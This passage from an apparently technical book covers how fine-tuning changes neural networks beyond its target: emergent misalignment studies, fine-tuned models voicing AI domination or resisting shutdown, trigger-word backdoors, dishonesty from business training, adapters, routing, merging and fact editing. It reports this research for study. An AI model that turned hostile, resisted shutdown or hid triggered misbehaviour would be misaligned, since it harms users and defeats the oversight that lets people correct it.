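Jung and colleagues select training examples whose combined gradient is close to this update, then fine-tune on them as usual, rather than applying the update directly. They tested this on OLMo-2-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, using different budgets. The rank correlation between predicted and actual drift was 0.967 when the target task was medical questions and 0.670 when it was emotional support conversations.

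The method's results depended on how much the target task and the protected behavior shared directions. For medical questions, 77% of the candidate examples would have improved the target task partly through directions to which the protected answers were sensitive. The method lowered the score on a truthfulness test by 0.038, compared with 0.062 to 0.083 for four other ways of choosing data, but it raised medical accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 to 3.9. For emotional support conversations, the share was only 8%, and scores on the protected mathematics test went up. These figures are averages of three runs. The method protects only the behavior that the reference set represents, and Jung and colleagues warn that gaps in the set can make the drift look smaller than it is. For the pedestrian detector, the manufacturer would need reference images that covered the man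 with the umbrella at dusk.

An update that starts with little overlap with the sensitive directions may gain more as training continues. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, studied why harmless fine-tuning weakens the safety training of language models. Even if the first training steps almost completely avoid the sensitive directions, the gradient changes as the weights move and can turn later steps towards them. Awasthi and colleagues treat this turning as a small error, which is reasonable when the overlap is large. When the overlap is close to zero, the turning may cause most of the movement into the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, this movement grows early in training at least as fast as the square of the training time, and the damage at least as fast as its fourth power. Doubling the training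 time therefore multiplies the minimum damage by 16. They confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but measuring the curvature that the proof requires would have taken too much computation.

An overlap score was calculated from the weight changes of two small language models after fine-tuning on seven datasets. When training updated all the weights, the score mostly separated the datasets that made the models harmful from the benign ones, though it missed one. For low-rank adapters, which add small trained matrices to frozen weights, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. The score requires the finished weight change, so an engineer could use it before testing the new model but not before training it.

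*AEGIS* (2026) describes a way to deal with the turning by correcting the update throughout training, in a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. At any step, about half of the layers had gradients that conflicted with what the model had already learned. The method removed the conflicting part, which averaged only 0.62% of the gradient's energy but would have accumulated over training. The correction made training take about 40% longer.

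All of these methods assume that engineers can identify the directions to protect, and researchers disagree about whether they can. Springer and colleagues found a few dominant directions for safety, whereas the case study *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* concluded that no distinct safety subspace exists. Overlap is also only one of several proposed explanations for side effects. According to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), each explanation implies a way to predict which datasets will cause side effects, but too few examples were known to test the predictions. The project therefore generates many such datasets so that researchers can compare the predictions with the results of fine-tuning.

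## How widely does narrow fine-tuning spread in practice?

The spillover theorem gives a minimum amount of spillover for small updates but does not bound the worst case. Experiments on large language models show how far the effects of ordinary fine-tuning can spread. The best-known finding is emergent misalignment, the misbehavior that narrow fine-tuning can cause on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) first reported it, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) is a longer study published in *Nature*.

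### From insecure code to hostile answers

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with a program, and the answer was code with a security flaw that went unmentioned. On tasks kept out of training, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original model rarely did.

They then asked eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They sampled many answers to each question, had a second language model score each answer for harm and coherence, and discarded the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave harmful or illegal advice.

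Coding requests were the target inputs here, and the eight questions were off-target inputs. The model chooses its answers partly at random, so a question belongs to the impact set if the probabilities of its answers have changed, and a single answer may not reveal that. If each question had a 20% misalignment rate, an engineer who asked each one once would have a 17% chance of seeing no misaligned answers. The researchers also selected the questions, so the misalignment rate on them doesn't measure how many ordinary conversations would go wrong.

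The rate rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, while weaker models showed almost no effect. An engineer therefore can't test the training data on a small model and assume that a larger one will behave the same way.

Three comparison models did not show similar misalignment. One was fine-tuned on secure code, and another was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The third was fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but in its training data the user asked for the flaws, for example for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent the examples imply matters more than their content alone. For impact analysis, this means fine-tuning on two datasets with identical answers can have very different side effects.

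The group also checked whether stopping training early would keep the skill and avoid the side effect. They trained an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on either secure or insecure code and tested it every 10 training steps. Fewer than one in ten of its answers were misaligned, so they also measured the probability it gave to misaligned options in multiple-choice questions. On this measure, the models trained on secure and insecure code diverged after about 40 steps. By then the model trained on insecure code had begun to write such code, but its ability to do so kept improving. The group concluded that early stopping is not a remedy, because stopping at step 40 would have left the skill only partly learned.

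Fine-tuning can also produce a model that misbehaves only when a particular word appears in the user's message, so tests without that word would miss the misbehavior.

Other kinds of bad advice have the same effect. OpenAI gives the example of a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice. When a user asked for ten ways to get money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank.

### Side effects of harmless data

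A manufacturer would normally keep insecure code and dangerous advice out of its training data, so the results for harmless data matter more for routine updates.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes the "weird generalization" experiments, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to respond with one of 208 obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) when asked to name a bird species. The model took on a broad 19th-century persona. For example, it stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models. When Clarke and colleagues trained two small ones on archaic names alone, at most 10% of the answers showed the persona.

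*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation. A language model first learns to predict text by many kinds of writers and characters. Fine-tuning on an example then shifts it towards the kind of character who would plausibly give that answer. Someone who uses Audubon's discarded bird names probably lives in the 19th century, and someone who hides flaws in code is probably malicious. This explanation also fits the comparison model trained on examples where users asked for insecure code, since supplying it on request is not a sign of malice. It suggests asking, as a rough check before training, what sort of person would have written the dataset.

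*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026), a small study, found that narrow fine-tuning changed a model's political opinions in ways Terry did not predict. Terry fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on fewer than 100 examples each, all of which named a favorite sports team. One copy learned to prefer teams from the American South and the other teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal, but both moved away from the original model in similar ways, with no clear political direction. When asked to rate its support for the US immigration enforcement agency from 0 to 9, the original model answered 5, while both fine-tuned models often answered 0. Some of this may be noise, because the fine-tuned models often could not explain their ratings coherently. They may also have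 learned to express opinions, which the original model usually declined to do.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* describes a search for small datasets, each of about 150 questions and answers, that look like ordinary training data but induce one of eight chosen behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or expressing distress. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion weights on each candidate and kept the 6,575 datasets that raised the behavior above its usual rate. One contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

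Of these datasets, 72% also induced their behavior in all five other models that the team tried, the largest with 14 billion weights. The side effects therefore come largely from the data, not from a quirk of one model. But the behaviors often remained rare, and some did not reappear when the team repeated the training. The team also searched for these datasets deliberately, so the total doesn't show how often an ordinary dataset has such an effect.

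Training data on business skills made Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial Anthropic model, more dishonest, and the company discovered this only after release. Anthropic left that part of the training out of the next version, Claude Opus 4.8. The commentator thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new version did somewhat worse in adversarial situations and against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads. He thought the removal was probably the cause, which would mean that taking data out also had side effects.

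### Why experts did not see it coming

When records are missing, software engineers estimate the impact of a change by asking a colleague who knows the system. This works poorly for fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) cites a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment.

The mass-production project tested the same ability with 21 machine-learning researchers. Each read several datasets and chose, from a list of eight, the behavior that each dataset would induce. In 63% of cases they chose a behavior that the dataset did induce. Guessing would have achieved 50%, because many datasets induce several behaviors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets in the test induced. When only the behavior that the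 search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21%, the model 57% and guessing 12.5%. The model predicted the behaviors better than the researchers did, but an engineer couldn't rely on it to rule out a side effect.

Soligo and colleagues also asked why training leads to the general behavior when the data demand only a narrow one. A model could satisfy a dataset of bad medical advice by giving bad advice on medicine alone. They found that this narrow solution exists, but they had to add a term to the training loss to reach it. The term was a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In its usual form, a loss of this kind is:

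loss = error on the training examples + λ · KL(original model's answers, new model's answers)

The second term compares answers to prompts outside the training topic, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes a difference. Ordinary fine-tuning has only the first term, so it doesn't penalize changes to those answers.

To compare the two solutions, Soligo and colleagues identified a direction in the model's internal signals for each. The general solution fitted the training data better, with a lower loss, and was more robust to small disturbances to what the model had learned. Such a solution is easier for training to find and stay in, which would explain why fine-tuning on narrow data so often produces it.

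Changing the training schedule doesn't seem to help. Zhang and colleagues tried several schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong case where the model fitted the data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. Explicitly preserving the old behavior works better. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that, in experiments on four behaviors and two models, a training penalty designed to do this confined a behavior more closely to the context where the model learned it.

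In the braking planner, the engineer got a narrow change by editing one table entry. To get one in a network, the engineer has to add a penalty. Like the method of Jung and colleagues, the penalty protects only the behavior that the chosen prompts represent.

### What the 2026 challenges leave standing

Several studies have cast doubt on how robust emergent misalignment is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on the risky advice again. The first phase produced misaligned answers, which confirmed the basic effect. In the second phase, 40 examples of sound advice were enough to remove most of the misalignment, which did not return in the third phase. This made it look as if a brief repair could protect the model permanently.

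However, the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and the repaired model could become misaligned again. The team also looked for a sudden turn in the weights that earlier researchers had linked to the onset of misalignment, but it did not consistently coincide with changes in the model's behavior.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of the training data but kept the content, in one case turning bad medical advice into computer code that returned the same advice. Datasets in code format produced less misalignment than those in advice format, with an average drop of 52.5%. They also disputed an earlier claim, which Soligo and colleagues repeat, that different harmful datasets push a model in the same internal direction. The directions for medical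 and financial advice were similar, but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made its answers worse.

The measured rate also depends on how researchers ask the questions and score the answers. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when they told models to reply in the form of Python code, a format that resembled the training data. Some of these answers came from models that had seemed unaffected. Rao and colleagues saw little change on a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests, because emergent misalignment mainly affects answers to harmless questions. The scoring is also imprecise. Li and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between their automatic scores and human scores on 200 answers.

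The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the starting model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to versions of a model saved at different points in its original training. Some versions became more misaligned and others slightly safer. A manufacturer that moves to a new base model therefore can't assume that its findings about a fine-tuning dataset still hold.

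The central observation still holds. Rao and colleagues reproduced it, and Li and colleagues found it in all 12 combinations of model and dataset they examined. But the evidence no longer supports treating a rate such as 20% as a fixed property of a dataset, or the effect as a uniform switch to an evil character that a few good examples can reverse.

### The training topic does not delimit the impact set

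*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tests most directly how far the effect spreads. The researchers combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers for each of the 12 combinations and tested each model on all 12. Misalignment was usually highest when the test prompt had the same task as the training data, while changing the topic made much less difference. A company that fine-tunes a model on medical advice should therefore expect the model's financial advice to change too.

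Repairs spread even more widely. Fine-tuning on good answers from almost any one combination brought the misalignment close to zero everywhere. These repairs may affect other behavior just as broadly.

So the impact set of a fine-tuning update can extend far beyond the topic of its data. If a dataset contains only e-scooter images, an engineer can't conclude that only the results on e-scooter images will change. The experiments above all used language models, and their rates don't carry over to a pedestrian detector, which has no persona to shift. But the detector also uses the same weights for target and off-target inputs, so an update meant for one can still affect the other.

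Some measurements predict the spread better than the topic does. The distance between inputs was a poor guide in the two-weight model, so a more useful comparison may be between the internal signals that prompts produce. Li and colleagues recorded these signals in the model before fine-tuning and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average of the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. This figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from whichever layer of each network gave the strongest correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern. An engineer could use such distances to decide which prompts to test first, but a large distance doesn't prove that a prompt is safe.

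Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a relationship between the rates themselves. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one domain and measured how often the behavior appeared there (p) and in another domain (q). Across models and training settings, the two rates roughly followed one line:

Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Each pair of domains has its own α and β. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a behavior that appears in 50% of answers in the training domain would appear in about 31% in the other domain, and one that appears in 84% would appear in about 54%.

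Training for longer or with a different learning rate mostly moved a model along the line, so less spread also meant less learning of the target behavior. The rank of a low-rank adapter hardly changed the line. Updating only the last three layers did reduce how much unsafe medical advice spread to do-it-yourself questions, with a slope β of 0.37, compared with 0.63 when the team updated only the first three. Flattery appeared about as often outside the training domain as inside it, whichever layers the team updated.

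The line is only a rough guide for a new model. When the researchers left one model out and predicted its rates from the others, the predictions typically accounted for 94% of the variation in flattery but only 67% in unsafe answers. An engineer also needs several fine-tuned models to estimate α and β, and has to know which behavior to measure. For Claude Opus 4.7, that would have meant suspecting that business training could cause dishonesty.

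## Do low-rank adapters confine change to the target task?

A low-rank adapter leaves every original weight unchanged, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will behave differently only on inputs from the target task. Mukherjee and colleagues found that an adapter's rank hardly affected how far a behavior spread.

### What an adapter changes

Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, tables of multipliers that turn one list of numbers into another. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry of such a matrix, W. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced for language models, freezes W and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. For an input signal x, the layer then computes:

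y = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Engineers choose the rank r to be far smaller than d and k. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training starts with small random numbers in A and zeros in B, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes, so the adapter initially adds nothing. Training then adjusts A and B but not W. Afterwards, engineers can keep the adapter in a separate file or merge it by adding BA to W, which makes the adapted model as fast as the original.

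As long as the adapter stays separate, an engineer can list exactly which parameters are new. Switching the adapter off restores the old model's behavior on every input, including untested ones. After a merge, restoring that behavior requires a saved copy of the original weights W.

With the adapter on, however, BA acts on every input. The matrix A reduces the signal x to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output. For example, if a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its rank-1 adapter has the row (1, 1) as A and a column containing 0.5 and 0 as B, the adapter adds 0.5 × (x₁ + x₂) to the first output. As in the two-weight model, this affects every input whose two numbers don't sum to zero. In general, the adapter leaves a layer's output unchanged only if BAx = 0. At rank 8, this usually requires the signal to satisfy eight equations exactly in every layer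 that has an adapter.

In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) assess reversibility and specificity (locality) separately when they compare ways of adapting language models. They rate LoRA positively on reversibility but find the evidence on specificity mixed.

### Most of the change is the same for every input

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, studied what adapters do to a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They trained rank-8 adapters for 18 language models on 26 benchmarks. Seventeen of these were tasks such as commonsense questions and text classification, and nine were behaviors such as answering in a given language or copying the input. For each input x, they recorded how much the adapter changed the hidden state h:

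F(x) = h_adapted(x) − h_base(x)

They then split F(x) into its average over all inputs, F̄, and a remainder that differs from input to input. The energy of the change is its average squared length, and the energies of the two parts add up:

E‖F(x)‖² = ‖F̄‖² + E‖F(x) − F̄‖²

If an adapter changes one input's hidden state by (3, 1) and another's by (3, −1), the shared shift is (3, 0), which accounts for 9 of the 10 units of energy (squared length) in each change, or 90%. In the experiments, the shared shift accounted for 83% of the energy on the tasks and 71% on the behaviors. Full fine-tuning gave a similar share on the tasks, 81%.

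Gröger and colleagues also replaced each adapter's output with its average, so that every input received the same shift. This kept about 85% of the adapter's improvement. They then trained "shift adapters", which learn only one constant vector per layer. Averaged over the tasks and models, these answered 74.6% of questions correctly, compared with 74.5% for the rank-8 adapters and 62.0% for the original models.

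An adapter can therefore produce most of its effect without computing anything about the particular input. A constant vector has no condition like the one in the braking planner, so it shifts the hidden states of target and off-target inputs alike. The effect on the answers can still vary, because the frozen layers combine the same shift with different hidden states.

The energy figures need some caution because even adapters with random weights moved a task's inputs in similar directions. The average cosine between the change for one input and the shared shift (1 means the same direction) was 0.84 for random adapters and 0.91 for trained ones. Some of the 83% therefore reflects how similar a task's inputs are to each other. The replacement experiment doesn't have this weakness, but removing the shared shift still left 61% of the gain on the tasks, so the part of the change that varies with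 the input can also produce much of the gain.

All of these measurements used new inputs from the adapter's training task. On inputs from other tasks, the adapter's effect may be stronger, weaker or in another direction, so engineers need separate tests to measure it.

### What adapters do to other tasks

Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, trained nine rank-64 adapters, each on a different dataset, for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. They tested every adapter on all the tasks, and a larger model graded the answers. The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct answers.

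| Adapter trained on | School math | Programming | Shop reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 9.8 | 21.6 | 63.6 | 51.5 |
| Math problems | 45.0 | 20.5 | 46.1 | 49.7 |
| Programming | 19.2 | 29.4 | 70.9 | 51.2 |
| Paraphrases | 8.6 | 20.8 | 12.1 | 46.8 |
| Film reviews | 12.8 | 22.2 | 85.6 | 91.5 |

The paraphrase adapter, trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, cut accuracy on shop reviews from 63.6% to 12.1%. Guessing at random among positive, negative and neutral would have done better, so the adapter probably changed how the model answers more than how well it understands the reviews. Training on programming data nearly doubled the math score, while training on math data slightly lowered the programming score.

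Krishna and colleagues trace many of these effects to statistical properties of the training data, such as answer length and label balance. When they raised the share of negative examples in a set of shop reviews from about 20% to 50%, keeping the topic the same, the resulting adapter scored 57.8% on film reviews instead of 77.2%.

Averaging can hide such failures. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026) gives each adapter one off-target score, averaged over three categories of test. With Krishna and colleagues' paraphrase adapter, the mean over the nine other tests fell by only about 6 points, although accuracy on shop reviews fell by 51.

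In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) trained a rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on 32,000 worked solutions to math problems, then ran 72 probes that ranged from similar problems to history and law. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school math problems, rose from 75.6% to 81.0%. But on a group of harder math tests, the adapted model kept only 44% of the original model's accuracy, and on multiple-choice questions in high school mathematics, accuracy fell from 55.6% to 1.1%.

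Much of this loss may come from the format of the answers. The multiple-choice probes allowed only 32 tokens, and a model that has learned to write out its working may run out of tokens before it gives a letter. On a test that allowed 1,024 tokens, accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 49.5%. The change in format is still a regression for change impact analysis, because it would break any program that expects a single letter.

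Scores on the history probes hardly changed, but the score on a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages fell from 85.5% to 71.0%. An engineer who probed only mathematics would have missed this drop.

In the same study, David and colleagues trained an adapter on deliberately corrupted data, in which each question came with its own correct final answer but the explanation for a different problem. This adapter cut accuracy on GSM8K from 77.6% to 23.7%. After they compressed it heavily, accuracy rose to 82.9%, apparently because compression weakened the few strong directions that did most of the damage. The compressed adapter also kept 97% of the original accuracy on the harder math tests. The clean adapter did much worse on those tests, although the two scored almost the same on GSM8K (81.0% for the clean adapter and 81.4% for the compressed one in the run with the 72 probes), so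 a test on the target task could not have told them apart. The difference remained when the clean adapter was given the same overall size as the compressed one.

An adapter's label is also an unreliable guide to what the adapter changes. Zou (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following*, tested an adapter trained to follow instructions. It raised the model's score on a numeric test from 13.3% to 63.2% but lowered the share of prompts on which the model obeyed every checkable instruction from 25.0% to 14.3%. This was the most extreme case. The pattern recurred in repeated training runs and on several models, though one configuration did not show it.

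*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found little or no change in text prediction, general knowledge or school math after training small adapters on narrow tasks. Some of these adapters had only about 55,000 weights, all in one layer of an 8-billion-weight model.

### Do adapters forget less than full fine-tuning?

Adapters' reputation for limited side effects goes back to *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024), in which adapters learned the target task substantially less well than full fine-tuning but better preserved the model's performance on other tasks.

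This left open whether adapters forget less only because they learn less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that had learned the new task equally well, and adapters still generally forgot less, although "it is not a guarantee". The adapters' forgetting came mostly from "intruder dimensions", strong new directions in the weight matrices that full fine-tuning does not create. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, on several tasks in turn. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with adapters. But final average accuracy over all tasks was lower with adapters (59.5%) than with full fine-tuning (64.5%).

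Other experiments found considerable forgetting with adapters. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), performance on the original domain dropped substantially when the adapter had no added protection. Penalizing changes to sensitive weights reduced this drop, but the adapter then learned less or more slowly. The penalty worked better when the data used to find those weights covered more of the original domain, much as the method of Jung and colleagues depends on its reference prompts.

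The comparison also depends on the learning rate. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced the 2024 result on GPT-2, a small early language model, when it used only the learning rate that was best for learning the new task. At lower rates, full fine-tuning too learned less and forgot less. After a search over learning rates, some fully fine-tuned version always learned more and forgot less than the adapter.

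Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect on target-task accuracy in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They trained models with 400 million weights to label user prompts as safe or unsafe. Full fine-tuning beat low-rank adapters by 2 to 3 points at conventional learning rates, but on one of the two model types the lead disappeared when the same search chose the rate for both methods. With either method, the trained models flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, while a larger model that had received instructions but no training on the task flagged 2% to 3%.

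An engineer who chooses an adapter over full fine-tuning may therefore get a smaller impact set, but has to measure both finished models to find out.

### A lower rank can spread behavior further

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found in one setting that lower-rank adapters had more side effects, even though they limit the weight change more. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment, then asked it the same eight unrelated questions that Betley and colleagues used. The share of misaligned answers was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. With full fine-tuning it was at most about 0.3%.

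Models trained at higher ranks also answered more of the questions with code, which the misalignment score is not suited to judging. But among coherent prose answers, the misalignment rate still fell from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little freedom to build a separate solution for writing insecure code, so training uses the model's existing general tendency toward malicious characters, which also produces insecure code. With more freedom, training can find a solution that stays closer to the task.

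The trend did not appear in the versions with 7 and 14 billion weights, where misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-weight model on bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers, so high capacity does not prevent spillover in general. An engineer can't rely on raising or lowering the rank to confine change to the target task.

### Switching an adapter on only for some inputs

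Since an adapter can stay separate from the frozen weights, ordinary code can decide when to use it. Let R(x) be a router, a rule that returns 1 if the adapter should handle the input x and 0 if it should not. Write W for all the frozen weights and BA for all the adapter's additions:

f_new(x) = f(x; W + BA) if R(x) = 1

f_new(x) = f(x; W) if R(x) = 0

Every input with R(x) = 0 gets the same computation as before the change, so the impact set lies inside the set of inputs that the router sends to the adapter. This holds for untested inputs and doesn't depend on how the adapter was trained. The routed set therefore gives an upper limit on the impact set, a limit that the spillover theorem could not provide. Like a program slice, it may include unaffected inputs but omits no affected ones.

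The guarantee holds only if the adapter is fully off for the other inputs. In a chat, it also covers only requests whose history contains no answers generated with the adapter on, because earlier answers become part of the next input.

How useful the limit is depends on the router. If the rule is hand-written, such as "use the adapter for customer accounts in this list", engineers can read the affected inputs from the code. If the router is itself a trained network, they can learn which inputs it selects only by running it, and retraining it changes the selection. In both cases, they can estimate the size of the impact set before anyone trains the adapter by running the router on stored inputs.

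Some systems blend adapters instead of switching them. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) selects 20 adapters for each input and weights them by relevance, so unrelated ones receive weights near zero. Even a weight near zero changes the computation, so when a system blends adapters on every input, no request is certain to be handled as before.

For the e-scooter change, switching the adapter on whenever an image shows a rider requires a component that can already tell riders from pedestrians. The detector can't do so reliably, which is why it needs the update. A hand-written rule could use the frozen detector's output instead. The frozen detector runs on every image, and the code uses successive images to estimate each reported pedestrian's speed. If any of them is moving faster than 10 km/h, the detector runs again with the adapter on.

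The detector's result on an image without a fast pedestrian then stays exactly the same. If the rule selects 4,000 of the manufacturer's 100,000 recorded images, the adapter can change the detector's results on at most those 4,000. The detector still finds the man with the umbrella at dusk as long as he walks and nobody fast is in the image. If an e-scooter passes, the switch turns the adapter on for the whole image, and the detector may lose him. The adapter can't help with a rider whom the frozen detector misses altogether, because that rider never triggers the switch.

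Engineers can limit the damage further by letting the second run only change the label "pedestrian" to "e-scooter rider", so that no reported road user can disappear. The worst new error is then that the car mistakes a walking person for a rider and brakes too early, which the SMIRK team would still count as a hazard. The second run also takes processor time, which could delay the camera check past its 50-millisecond limit.

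### Merging and stacking remove the limit

Merging an adapter into the base weights avoids the extra computation of running it separately, but every input then passes through W + BA, so no request uses the original weights. Adding several adapters together has the same result. The model becomes W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + …, so an input meant for one adapter passes through all of them, even though each was trained with only the frozen weights.

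Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, merged four public adapters for mathematics, code, general language and medicine into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on GSM8K and from 62.8% to 44.5% on a programming test, although one adapter was for mathematics and another for code. Adding each adapter at half strength brought accuracy back to 70.5% on GSM8K but only to 56.1% on the programming test. None of the four adapters had clearly improved GSM8K accuracy on its own, so the recovery may only mean that a weaker merge changes the model less.

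According to *HiP-LoRA* (2026), adapters that look harmless when tested alone can together push a model far from its original behavior. With one common merging rule, scores changed by an average of 13.8 points, compared with 4.7 points for adapters whose training had limited how far they could alter the strongest directions of each weight matrix. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that merging can also bring back reasoning text that then leaks into the answers, because the adapters conflict in the model's final layers.

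Merging several adapters to guard against the router choosing the wrong one can make answers worse. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) tested this with adapters that each stored the contents of different documents. Answers got steadily worse as the number of merged adapters rose from one to five, even when the merge contained exactly the adapters a question needed.

The testing effort also grows quickly. Four adapters allow 11 combinations of two or more, and each is a different model. If the router switches on at most one adapter at a time, there are only five models to test, the frozen one and four adapted ones.

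Merging also makes good records more important. Aharon and colleagues found an adapter published for Llama 3.1 but trained on Llama 3. Including it in the merge increased the loss on GSM8K from about 9 points to about 22. In a random sample of 80 public adapters, they found that only 7.5% both listed the correct base model and were large enough to have any effect. A trace link from each adapter to the exact version of its frozen model would catch the base-model mismatch.

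Suppose the manufacturer later trains another adapter for night driving. When a rider appears at night, both switches are on. The engineers can give one adapter priority, train a third adapter on images of riders at night, or add the two together and test the sum as a new model, since neither adapter's test results cover it. If they replace the frozen detector, the old results no longer apply, and they have to retest every adapter and probably retrain it.

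## Can one fact or behavior be edited without side effects?

When engineers fine-tune a network, with or without an adapter, gradient descent produces the weight change, and they find out afterwards what else it altered. Model editing instead calculates a small weight change that alters one chosen fact or behavior, under the constraint that certain other outputs stay the same. That constraint covers only the inputs engineers list, and the usual tests are too weak to show how much the other outputs have changed.

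### Finding a fact and rewriting it

Most of this research concerns facts in language models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called ROME, which begins by looking for where a model retrieves a fact. This step, called causal tracing, takes three runs of the model. In the first, GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 1.5 billion weights, is given "The Space Needle is in downtown" and continues with "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add noise to the signals for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" unlikely. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal signal, at a single layer and word, to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that signal carries much of the information needed for the answer.

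Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one signal, in layer 15 at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes every word separately.

ROME therefore treats a weight matrix W in one of these blocks as a memory. The signal k that reaches W at the end of the subject's name is the key, and the output Wk is the value stored under it. To change a fact, ROME computes the subject's key by averaging over 50 short lead-in texts, then searches for a value that would make the model give the new answer, keeping the weights fixed. It then changes W so that the key produces this value, while changing the outputs for a sample of other keys from Wikipedia text as little as possible.

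ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) presented in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, edits thousands together and spreads the change over several layers. For each layer it looks for the weight change Δ that minimizes:

Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The first sum runs over the edited keys kᵢ and measures how far each output is from its new value mᵢ. The second is the preservation term. It runs over the protected keys kⱼ, whose outputs should stay the same, and λ sets how much they count. Because both terms are squares, a single formula gives the answer:

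Δ = R Kᵀ (K Kᵀ + λ P Pᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the edited keys, the columns of P are the protected keys, and R is the new values minus the old outputs. The inverse plays the same role as in the method of Jung and colleagues, here for the directions that the protected keys use heavily. The keys from the model's original training are unavailable, so MEMIT estimates P Pᵀ from a sample of text.

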